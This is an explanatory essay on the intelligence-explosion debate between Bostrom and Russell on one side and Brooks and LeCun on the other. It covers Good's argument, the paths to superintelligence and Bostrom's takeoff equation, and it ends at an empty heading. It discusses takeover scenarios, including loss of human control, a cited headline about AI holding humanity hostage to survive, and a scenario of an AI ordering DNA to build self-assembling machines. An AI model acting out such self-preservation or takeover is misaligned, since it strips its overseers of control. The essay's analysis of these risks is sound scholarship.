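# Will machines rapidly surpass human thought? Bostrom and Russell against Brooks and LeCun

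## Who the four are and what they disagree about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until machines far surpass human thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that machines could exceed human cognition, perhaps quickly, and that people should prepare for this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun accept that machines may one day exceed human cognition, but they reject the idea of a sudden leap across every kind of thinking at once.

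### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He said little about how this would happen, except that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on the history of such fears, quotes earlier warnings from newspapers of the mid-1940s that room-sized calculators might turn from "the controlled monster" into "the monster in control".

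The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good. Bostrom, in a passage of his book *Superintelligence* that Bookmate reproduces, credits Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, with perhaps the first statement of the whole scenario. Good had sketched it in a lecture at IBM in 1959. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965, and it goes roughly like this:

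1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design machines better than any that people can design, which includes itself, since people designed it.
4. Its successors could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

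Given the definition, the first three steps are hard to fault. Most of the argument about speed is over the fourth, which needs further support. Each machine might well design a better successor, but if each improvement were smaller or took more resources than the last, progress would level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's paragraph and treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" (using intelligence to get more intelligence) as an open problem.

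People often quote Good's conclusion without its proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes the line that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good was still hopeful. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would do so within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but not against his argument, because the argument concerns what follows once such a machine exists.

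The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in his essay *Technological Singularity* and gave the event the name by which it became widely known. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030. Bostrom, a philosopher, then defined the terms of Good's argument, and in 2014 he wrote an equation for the speed of the change that broke the fourth step into quantities people can argue about separately.

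### The terms

*Superintelligence* is Bostrom's successor to Good's concept of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom (2003) defined it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as a mind far better than the best human ones in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among the fields as well as creative work in science. His 2014 book words the definition slightly differently, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it could only play chess. Neither does a corporation or the scientific community. Each can do things no single person can, but Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and worse than individuals in many fields.

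Others define superintelligence differently. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that describes it as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In the same report, Max Tegmark of MIT gives a clear case: a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. That is much harder to achieve than beating the best single brain, so two people who give the same date for superintelligence may have quite different machines in mind.

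*Human-level AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do about the full range of mental work a person can. Definitions vary here too, and LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. It comes in degrees, and a program that writes some of its successor's code is a weak case. A laboratory could have a good deal of this without an intelligence explosion, which requires each gain to take less time than the one before.

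A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further on feedback and tasks. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used in training. A company can increase it by using more chips or better ones, or by running them for longer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A high score shows that a system can do those problems, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about what else it shows.

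### The four

Bostrom was born in Sweden and has a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. According to his press page, *Media resources and contact information*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and he is now founder and Director of Research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. *Superintelligence* (2014) made him known outside philosophy and is the text that sceptics usually have in mind. He thinks events have begun to bear it out. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told an interviewer in 2025, "It's all happening now". But he is not among those who want to stop AI development. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as described in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI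 Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that a delay in medical progress would cause. On some assumptions, the best course in his models is to hurry towards AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Russell entered this dispute in 2014 with a contribution to Edge, a website where scientists debate one another, and set out his full case in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

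Brooks became known for arguing with his own field. Robots of the 1980s typically scanned a room, built a map of it in memory and planned a path before moving. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he instead proposed layers of simple behaviours that respond directly to the world. Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* that Brooks co-founded the company now known as iRobot the same year. iRobot launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT and a co-founder of the robotics company Robust.AI. He argues mostly on his own website, in essays such as *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025). His main text in this dispute is "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" (2017).

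LeCun helped to create deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks on which all current LLMs depend. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both since taken the other side of this argument. He led AI research at Meta for years and then founded AMI Labs, which works on *world models*. A system uses these internal models to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. LeCun entered the dispute in print in 2019 with "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short *Scientific American* article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

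### The exchanges

The main encounters, in order:

- 2014: Russell and Brooks take opposite sides on Edge, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI".
- 2017: Brooks publishes "Seven Deadly Sins", his list of the errors behind forecasts of a leap.
- 2019: LeCun and Russell argue on Facebook, with Bengio and others, about whether a smarter machine would have any reason to resist people.
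- 2023: LeCun, still at Meta, says repeatedly that machines will surpass people one day, and that LLMs will not be the ones to do it.
- Autumn 2026: the quarrel breaks out again over whether to slow AI development down.

The last of these began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's maker, Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call to slow the development of the most advanced systems. LeCun answered in a lecture in Paris on 16 September. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he attributed such warnings partly to a wish to look ethical and to "an enormous superiority complex", then objected on technical grounds that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Russell thought Amodei's proposal too weak. He told NDTV that Amodei had been driving at a cliff at 60 miles an hour and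 now proposed 40, when the situation called for a barrier that no system could pass until its makers had shown it to be safe. He added that Amodei's essay also recognises this. In response to the suspicion that the warnings are salesmanship, Russell pointed out that Turing had no technology shares when he gave a similar warning in 1951. That is a fair reply, but the motives of either side are very little evidence of what machines will do.

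On 28 September the argument returned to Good's fourth step. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported on a paper in which Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, and two days later Elon Musk declared that the singularity had begun. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* treats the proof as still unconfirmed. In the same account, LeCun responded that current systems still cannot do physical and practical things that a child picks up naturally, which could be true even if the proof holds.

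### Three questions

The debate involves at least three questions, and someone can answer each independently, though people on both sides tend to argue as if there were only one.

Feasibility is the question whether a machine could surpass human thought at all, by any method and at any date.

Speed is how long the *takeoff*, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, would last. Bostrom's categories range from minutes or days to decades or centuries. Speed is separate from how soon human-level AI will arrive, though the two are easy to confuse. A person could expect human-level AI next year and a slow takeoff after it, or expect human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence within the same week.

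The question of generality is whether a machine that becomes very good at some kinds of mental work would become good at the rest as a result. If not, a machine with superhuman ability in mathematics might be good only at mathematics, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be reached one field at a time.

| | Could machines surpass people? | How fast would the takeoff be? | Would the ability be general? |
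|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Days, months or a few years are likelier than decades | Yes, by the definition of superintelligence |
| Russell | Yes, with AGI perhaps one to four years away | Could be fast, but his case does not depend on it | Yes; he expects success in mathematics to extend to other sciences |
| Brooks | Possibly, in the long run | No leap; progress is slow and deployment slower | No; good performance at one task says little about wider competence |
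| LeCun | Yes, eventually, but not by way of LLMs | Gradual, with no single decisive moment | Doubts that any intelligence is fully general, the human kind included |

The feasibility column contains no flat "no", so neither Brooks nor LeCun holds that machines cannot think. Brooks has long maintained that people are themselves a kind of machine, so he could hardly object in principle. But the two sceptics differ on how much internal models of the world matter. Brooks built his career on robots that do without elaborate ones, while LeCun believes that the lack of a good one holds present systems back.

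Bostrom and Russell also differ over speed. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports Russell's estimate of one to four years for AGI, which covers the arrival of human-level machines and not what happens next. He is not very concerned about how fast things move after that. His question, as he put it to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, is "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?", and it would be just as hard to answer if the entities took fifty years to become that powerful. Asked whether people would lose control quickly or slowly, he said it could be either. In the slow version, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, the same thing happens at every level of companies and governments, and people who no longer do the thinking gradually lose the ability to do it. This scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion,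 so an objection that refutes Bostrom on takeoff could leave most of Russell's case intact.

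## Why a machine could think better than a person

Feasibility is the least disputed of the three questions, but it still needs an argument because past predictions have been poor. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) notes that forecasters in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded by about a year every year. He thinks this shows that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but not by how much. He was fairly cautious about dates. Surveys of researchers at the time implied a 10% chance that human-level machines would still not exist in 2075, and he thought that figure was too low.

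### Five paths

The most important path here is artificial intelligence, meaning software that people write or train. One argument that it can succeed is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do the same. Bostrom takes this argument seriously but weakens it considerably. He estimates that rerunning the relevant evolution in a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10¹⁶. At the rate hardware had been improving, a century of progress would barely reach the bottom of his estimated range. A well-designed search could be far more efficient than natural selection, but he couldn't say whether it would cut the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

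The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in 10³⁰. Evolution's success therefore shows that intelligence is possible, but gives little evidence of how hard it is to produce.

The brain is better evidence. Elsewhere Bostrom calls it the "one physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence", and researchers can work out its principles piece by piece. He expects them to find the main ones eventually, though the machine they build from them might be no more like a brain than an aeroplane is like a bird.

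*Whole brain emulation* would copy a particular brain instead. Technicians would preserve the brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run it. This would require understanding how the individual parts behave, but not how thinking works. It would also require a daunting amount of detail. Biologists had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of a roundworm, *C. elegans*, by the mid-1980s, but nobody had emulated even that network when Bostrom wrote his book. A wiring map leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Bostrom cited one estimate that the technology for a human emulation might exist around the middle of this century, with a wide margin of error.

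Biological enhancement would make cleverer people. Parents using IVF could choose among embryos by their genes. Bostrom calculates that, with complete knowledge of the common genetic variants involved, picking the better of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points on average, and picking the best of a hundred about 19. Fifty times as many embryos therefore gives less than five times the gain. Selecting repeatedly over generations would work better, and if laboratories could grow sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells, they could fit ten or more generations into a few years. The children would still need two decades to grow up, so Bostrom expected no large effect before mid-century and only weak forms of superintelligence after that.

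Bostrom has little hope for brain–computer interfaces. Implants carry risks of infection and bleeding, and healthy people already take in data quickly, with the retina alone transmitting nearly 10 million bits per second. The slow part is making sense of the data. Zheng and Meister (2024) give figures that support him, estimating that human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while a person's overall throughput is about 10. An implant would speed up the input, which is already fast. Speeding up the processing would require replacing most of the brain with something as capable, and anyone who could build that would already have human-level AI.

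The last path is better networks and organisations, in which people and software pool their abilities. Bostrom expects these mostly to help progress on the other paths.

The number of paths to superintelligence matters because if one fails, researchers can continue along another. Progress on one can also help the rest. For example, genetically enhanced scientists might build a machine that present scientists cannot. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knows which will do so first.

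The reasoning is sound, but counting five paths overstates its strength. By Bostrom's own account, a really powerful brain interface would require human-level AI, and an internet that "woke up" would itself be one. That leaves AI, emulation and enhancement. How much better three paths are than one depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. If all three depend on the same unknown, it stays at 50%. The truth is probably somewhere between, because AI and emulation would both fail if digital hardware could not do what neurons do, but emulation could succeed without a theory of intelligence, and AI without a brain scanner.

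### Three ways of being superintelligent

Bostrom describes one kind of superior mind, a *speed superintelligence*, that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a little over 27 years of thinking in a day. Bostrom says it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

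The rest of the world would not speed up with the mind. A dropped teacup would seem to take over an hour to reach the carpet (Bostrom's estimate of several hours is too high), and a cell culture that needs a day to grow would seem to take 27 years. Extra speed therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting, and much less where progress depends on experiments.

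A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a system does best at tasks that can be divided into parts, and that it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

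A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It is the hardest of the three to picture because we have no example, so Bostrom argues by comparison with animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, but they lack complex language and cannot make long-term plans. Chimpanzees and dolphins can't match people even with training. People evidently have some specialised mental machinery that other animals lack, and a mind with a further ability as useful as language would be superintelligent relative to us. Bostrom also points out that some work can't be divided among many people. One genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, which an office building full of hack writers probably could not have done.

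Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so it may not matter much which comes first. But the distinction matters when judging his evidence, because most of his figures for machines concern speed and size, while the claim that alarms people is about quality.

### What the numbers show

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's comparison of brains with computers. The main entries are these:

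| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | Neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second | A processor ticks about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull and the body's energy | A warehouse or larger |
| Copying | Slow, and each new brain starts without its parents' knowledge | Quick and exact, up to the limit of the hardware |
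| Editing | Very hard to experiment on while alive | Researchers can change a setting and see what happens |

The ratio of ten million in the first row is the figure most likely to mislead, because a neuron and a transistor don't do the same amount of work each time they switch, and the brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, instead estimates how fast a system can move information around inside itself. On that measure, the brain was level with the supercomputers of the time or up to about ten times faster.

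A processor's clock speed is not the speed at which it thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that the A100, a chip widely used for AI, needs about 30 clock ticks to read from its nearest store of data and 200 to 350 to read from the next nearest. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a later book on AI risk, makes the argument from speed more carefully by allowing a thousand transistor operations for each neural event. At a billion operations a second, against a hundred firings for a neuron, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. But the figure of a thousand is an assumption, and nobody can say how many operations an insight takes until somebody has written a program that has insights.

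Even a real speed-up may help little. Bostrom's first chapter contains an example, though he uses it to explain why early AI programs failed. In a simple logical system with five axioms, a program that tries every combination must check 3,125 of them to find a five-line proof, and about 9 × 10³⁴ to find a fifty-line one. Each extra line multiplies the work by five, so a machine 10,000 times faster could manage proofs only five lines longer in the same time, and one ten million times faster only ten lines longer. A good mathematician gets further by seeing which combinations are not worth trying, which is an advantage in quality of thought that faster hardware doesn't provide.

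Signal speed matters because it limits size. If a signal must cross a system and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain made of neurons has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. It is less clear that such size would help. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a press interview in which Bengio, who had not yet changed sides, made the informed guess that whales and elephants may have run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that machines might run into it too. Machines would then be about as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge.

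Copying is the strongest item on the list because it does not require the machine to be cleverer than anyone, and it seems to follow from what software is. Once a program could do the work of one good engineer, its owners could run as many copies as their computers could handle. The copies could also pool what they learn, and Bostrom imagines a billion of them synchronising every hour. That comes close to MegaEarth, except that MegaEarth's geniuses are all different people, whereas copies of one program would share its blind spots. The copies would help most with work that can be divided up.

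The ability to edit a machine is the advantage that most directly affects the quality of its thinking. A researcher can add units to a network, test the result and undo the change, which no surgeon can do with a patient's brain. Engineers could also give a machine dedicated circuitry for programming or business strategy, much as evolution gave us circuitry for vision. But researchers may not know which changes would help. Bostrom calls the difficulty of making further gains recalcitrance, and the speed of any takeoff depends heavily on it.

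### Where the sceptics stop

LeCun accepts nearly all of this. He has long said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his conversation with the Google executive Manyika, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will match people in all domains, including science. His objection to the word "general" doesn't contradict this view.

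LeCun disagrees with Bostrom about what it will take for machines to surpass human thought. He thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that larger versions of present systems will not supply them. He scorns the idea that ten people working in secret could solve the problem, because a problem that hard needs the whole scientific community. Bostrom had thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon hit on the right insight and write a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer. If LeCun's breakthroughs arrive, though, the resulting machines will still have the advantages of copying and editing that Bostrom describes.

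Brooks concedes less. In his answer to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), he complained that people grossly overestimate what machines can do now and will do in the next few decades. In the predictions he has put dates on, even modest general abilities are decades away. He also suggests, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, that people may not be intelligent enough to understand or build an AI at their own level. He thinks most of us would accept this about every other animal on Earth.

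Brooks also compares building human-level AI to leaving a planet. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. He argues that we don't know how deep our "gravity well" is in AI because we don't know how to build human-level intelligence. This is a real gap in the case for feasibility. People on the bigger planet might be unable to reach orbit even though it is physically possible, and we might likewise be unable to build human-level intelligence even though the brain shows that it is physically possible. Bostrom similarly admits that evolution's success puts only an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to produce, and that limit could be far beyond present engineering.

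It is harder to believe that building an intelligence takes more intelligence than people have. Brooks says only "perhaps", and he conflates understanding an intelligence with building one. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it. Modern engineers are in a somewhat similar position, since they choose a training method and often discover afterwards what the network can do. LeCun, who had spent years trying to teach machines by having them predict video, told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. If people today are not intelligent enough to build such a machine, Bostrom's slow biological path gives them a way to raise more intelligent successors who might be.

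## Bostrom's equation for the speed of takeoff

If people build a machine that thinks about as well as they do, superintelligence might follow within a week or take another century. Bostrom devotes the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* to this interval. He thinks a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive, and he organises his reasons around a short equation.

### Three speeds

In Bostrom's account, a takeoff starts when a machine reaches the *human baseline*, the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools that people in developed countries had in 2014. He fixes the year so that the baseline does not rise when people get better tools. A system reaches the higher *civilization baseline* when it matches the combined ability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond that combined ability. A machine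 could therefore count as superintelligent by Bostrom's usual definition while its takeoff was still under way.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last, because this decides what people could do about them:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use the institutions and monitoring systems they already had, but they would have little time to build new ones.
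- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost nothing would help except preparations from before it began.

Bostrom concedes that history contains no example of a fast or moderate takeoff. The nearest parallels are the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia. His case for an explosive takeoff therefore rests on a theory of how machine intelligence would grow.

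### The equation and the crossover

The theory begins with this:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. O, the optimization power, is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. R, the recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling O or halving R doubles the rate of progress.

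As it stands, the equation is close to a definition, so it can hardly be wrong. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until somebody says how to measure its three quantities, and he notes that anyone who knew the effort and the rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance. People can still dispute his view of what would happen around human level, where he expects effort to rise and thinks recalcitrance could well fall.

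Effort would rise at first because people would try harder. A machine that had just matched a person would attract money, staff and computers. Most of the work would still come from outside the machine, either from its own project or from the rest of the world. But the machine would contribute more as it improved, and at some point it might contribute more than everyone else together:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

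Bostrom calls this point the *crossover*. Beyond it, any gain in the machine's ability also adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, uses Google to show how far ordinary feedback is from a crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its own employees, who perhaps use it for only a couple of minutes a day, would save about 0.05% of their working time. Google's next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast, a difference too small to notice. If Google also drove its employees' cars, planned their meals and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

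The guide's author doubts that Bostrom has shown that a machine would reach the crossover quickly. A comment beneath the guide points out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time, yet these projects don't come to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. More effort may not even bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the guide finds surprisingly little trace of this in graphs of technical progress. That is one example from another field, but it tests an assumption that Bostrom mostly takes for granted.

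### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom works through two cases mathematically. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the machine, which puts all its intelligence, I, into improving itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant. The solution is I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the starting level, so intelligence grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals.

Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP, a blog from the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest. Its balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Bostrom suggests that a machine's doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, if it could improve by rewriting software or using existing computers. The doubling time would be longer if each step required new chips or factories.

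In the other case, recalcitrance falls as the machine improves. Bostrom starts with a machine whose capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, c. For constant effort to produce steady doublings, the recalcitrance must halve each time, so R = 1/I. He then supposes that this continues once the machine joins in. Total effort becomes c + I, and the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

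At the crossover the machine contributes as much as everyone else, so I = c and the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Just before the eighteenth month the machine's capacity has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. Bostrom doesn't believe the capacity would become infinite, since the machine would reach physical limits first. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

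The singularity result depends heavily on the premise of constant effort. Bostrom takes the 18 months from the historical progress of software and of computer chips, whose computing power per dollar doubled about that often, a trend known as Moore's law. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital. If effort had doubled every time capacity doubled, recalcitrance would have stayed constant, and the same history would support the exponential case rather than the singularity.

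### How much depends on one exponent

A worked example shows how sensitive the result is. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real machine. Suppose that the machine does all the work on itself, so that O = cI, and that recalcitrance changes with intelligence as R = R₀ × I^p. The exponent p says how quickly improvement gets harder. If p is 1, recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles. If p is 0, recalcitrance stays the same, and if p is −1, it halves. Let I be 1 at the start and c/R₀ be 1 a year. Then:

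dI/dt = I^(1−p)

The solution is I = (1 + pt)^(1/p), or e^t when p is 0, with t in years.

| p | Intelligence after five years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 999 years |
| 0.5 | About 12 | About 61 years |
| 0 | About 148 | About 7 years |
| −1 | Already infinite, after one year | Just under a year |

If a thousandfold gain counts as a takeoff, p = 1 and p = 0.5 give slow takeoffs on Bostrom's scale, while p = 0 and p = −1 give moderate ones. None is fast, but only because c/R₀ is 1 per year. At 1 per hour, even p = 1 would give a thousandfold gain in about six weeks.

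Small differences in p matter most around zero. With p at 0.1, intelligence after five years is about 58. With p at −0.1, it is 1,024 after five years and becomes infinite after ten. Predicting a takeoff from this equation therefore requires knowing p quite precisely, as well as the rate c/R₀. Bostrom measures neither. He admits that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized" and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, though he can't rule out a slow one. He bases that conclusion on a judgement about what recalcitrance is probably like, which can't be derived from the equation.

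Measurements of how much AI speeds up research give some evidence about p, but only for the present. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular formula for growth. Returns could later improve or decline.

### Overhangs

One of Bostrom's main reasons why recalcitrance might be low at human level is that useful resources, which he calls *overhangs*, might already be available to a new machine.

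A *hardware overhang* exists if there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of human-level software at great speed when somebody first writes it. If the first such program ran on a personal computer, its owners could expand it by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars. If it needed a supercomputer, expanding it would cost far more.

A *content overhang* is a stock of knowledge that the machine has not yet absorbed. Bostrom imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at a computer's speed. Within a few weeks it masters the Library of Congress and knows more than any human, without any improvement to its basic design. He also mentions an algorithm overhang, a store of ready-made improvements to the program, but thinks it less likely.

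Comments in the reading group object that developers would probably have used these resources up already. A machine that reads well must have learnt to read somehow, so its makers would have had little reason to keep the internet from it until it reached human level. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, they should have bought that earlier too. One commenter adds that overhangs are one-off gains. Another replies that a machine below some threshold might be unable to use the resources at all, but concedes that the threshold would then need explaining.

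*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls the arguments circular. It argues that the speed of takeoff depends on how long researchers need to get from one version of the machine to a better one, and that Bostrom gives no reason to think this would take a week, even if a machine might digest a library in that time. Bostrom also suggests that a single missing insight could carry AI from below human level to far above it, but the essay objects that this describes a fast takeoff without showing that one is likely. The objection is mostly fair, although Bostrom presents several of these scenarios only as possibilities.

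The history of LLMs supports the critics on content. Developers trained LLMs on much of the public internet long before anyone thought they were as capable as a person, so a future LLM is unlikely to reach human level before it has read that material. The evidence on hardware is mixed. Developers already use enormous data centres, as the critics expected, but training a large model takes far more calculation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. Some hardware overhang therefore probably remains.

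Even so, a one-off gain has a limited effect in the equation. With constant recalcitrance and the numbers in the worked example, a sudden tenfold jump brings every later milestone forward by 2.3 years but doesn't change the doubling time. The jump would matter more if it carried the machine past the crossover, because the machine could then drive its own improvement.

### Data, hardware and experiments

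Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacks Bostrom's argument by giving reasons for recalcitrance to rise. He first shows that if effort and recalcitrance both increase in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate settles towards a constant and intelligence rises in a straight line instead of exploding, as in the worked example with p = 1. Benthall wrongly writes that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could rise. Just after introducing the equation, Bostrom says that people often make the easiest improvements first and find the later ones harder. He compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in quickly, the middle is slow, and the last few pieces are easy again.

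Benthall's more original argument concerns prediction, which he thinks any intelligent system must be good at. He models the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, one that starts with *prior* beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and revises them as data come in. There are four ways it could improve:

- It could calculate its revisions more accurately, but it can't do better than perfect accuracy.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
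- It could start with better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without learning something from data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

The machine can therefore improve itself only so much by rewriting its own code. After that it needs more hardware and data, which may become harder to get. Benthall says this is not a decisive argument against an explosion, but he concludes that regulators should pay more attention to data and computing hardware than to algorithms.

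He is right that a mind can't think its way to facts it has no evidence for, but we can infer little from this about where the limit lies. Perfect reasoning from the data people already have might be far beyond human reasoning, and a machine could pass us well before its recalcitrance became infinite. In some fields a machine can also generate new data itself, since a program can check a proof or run code and learn from the result. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks where it can't. Benthall's bottleneck is therefore likely to be tight in biology or politics and much looser in mathematics.

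*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that experiments on real chemicals, machines and people take time, and that a superintelligence would need factories, power supplies and permits. A commenter replies with one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receives the protein by courier and builds tiny self-assembling machines within days. The essay's author answers that the courier would bring very little protein, and that anything larger would need laboratories, which take time to build. The time that physical work takes is a good objection to the idea that a machine could take over the world in an afternoon. It has less force against a rapid growth in intelligence, because an AI improving software mainly needs computers for its experiments, though training runs can also take months.

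### What the equation measures

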